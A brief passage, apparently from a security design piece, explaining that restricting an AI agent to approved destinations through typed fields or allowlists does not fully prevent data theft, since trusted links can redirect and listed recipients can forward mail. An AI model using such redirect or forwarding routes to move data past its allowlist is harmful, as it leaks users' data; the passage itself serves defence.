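A typed field can limit an agent to approved destinations, but those destinations may pass the data on. OpenAI warns that a list of trusted websites isn't a complete defence against data theft, because a link to a trusted site can redirect to one that isn't on the list. A fixed list of recipients has a similar weakness if one of the listed addresses forwards its mail elsewhere.
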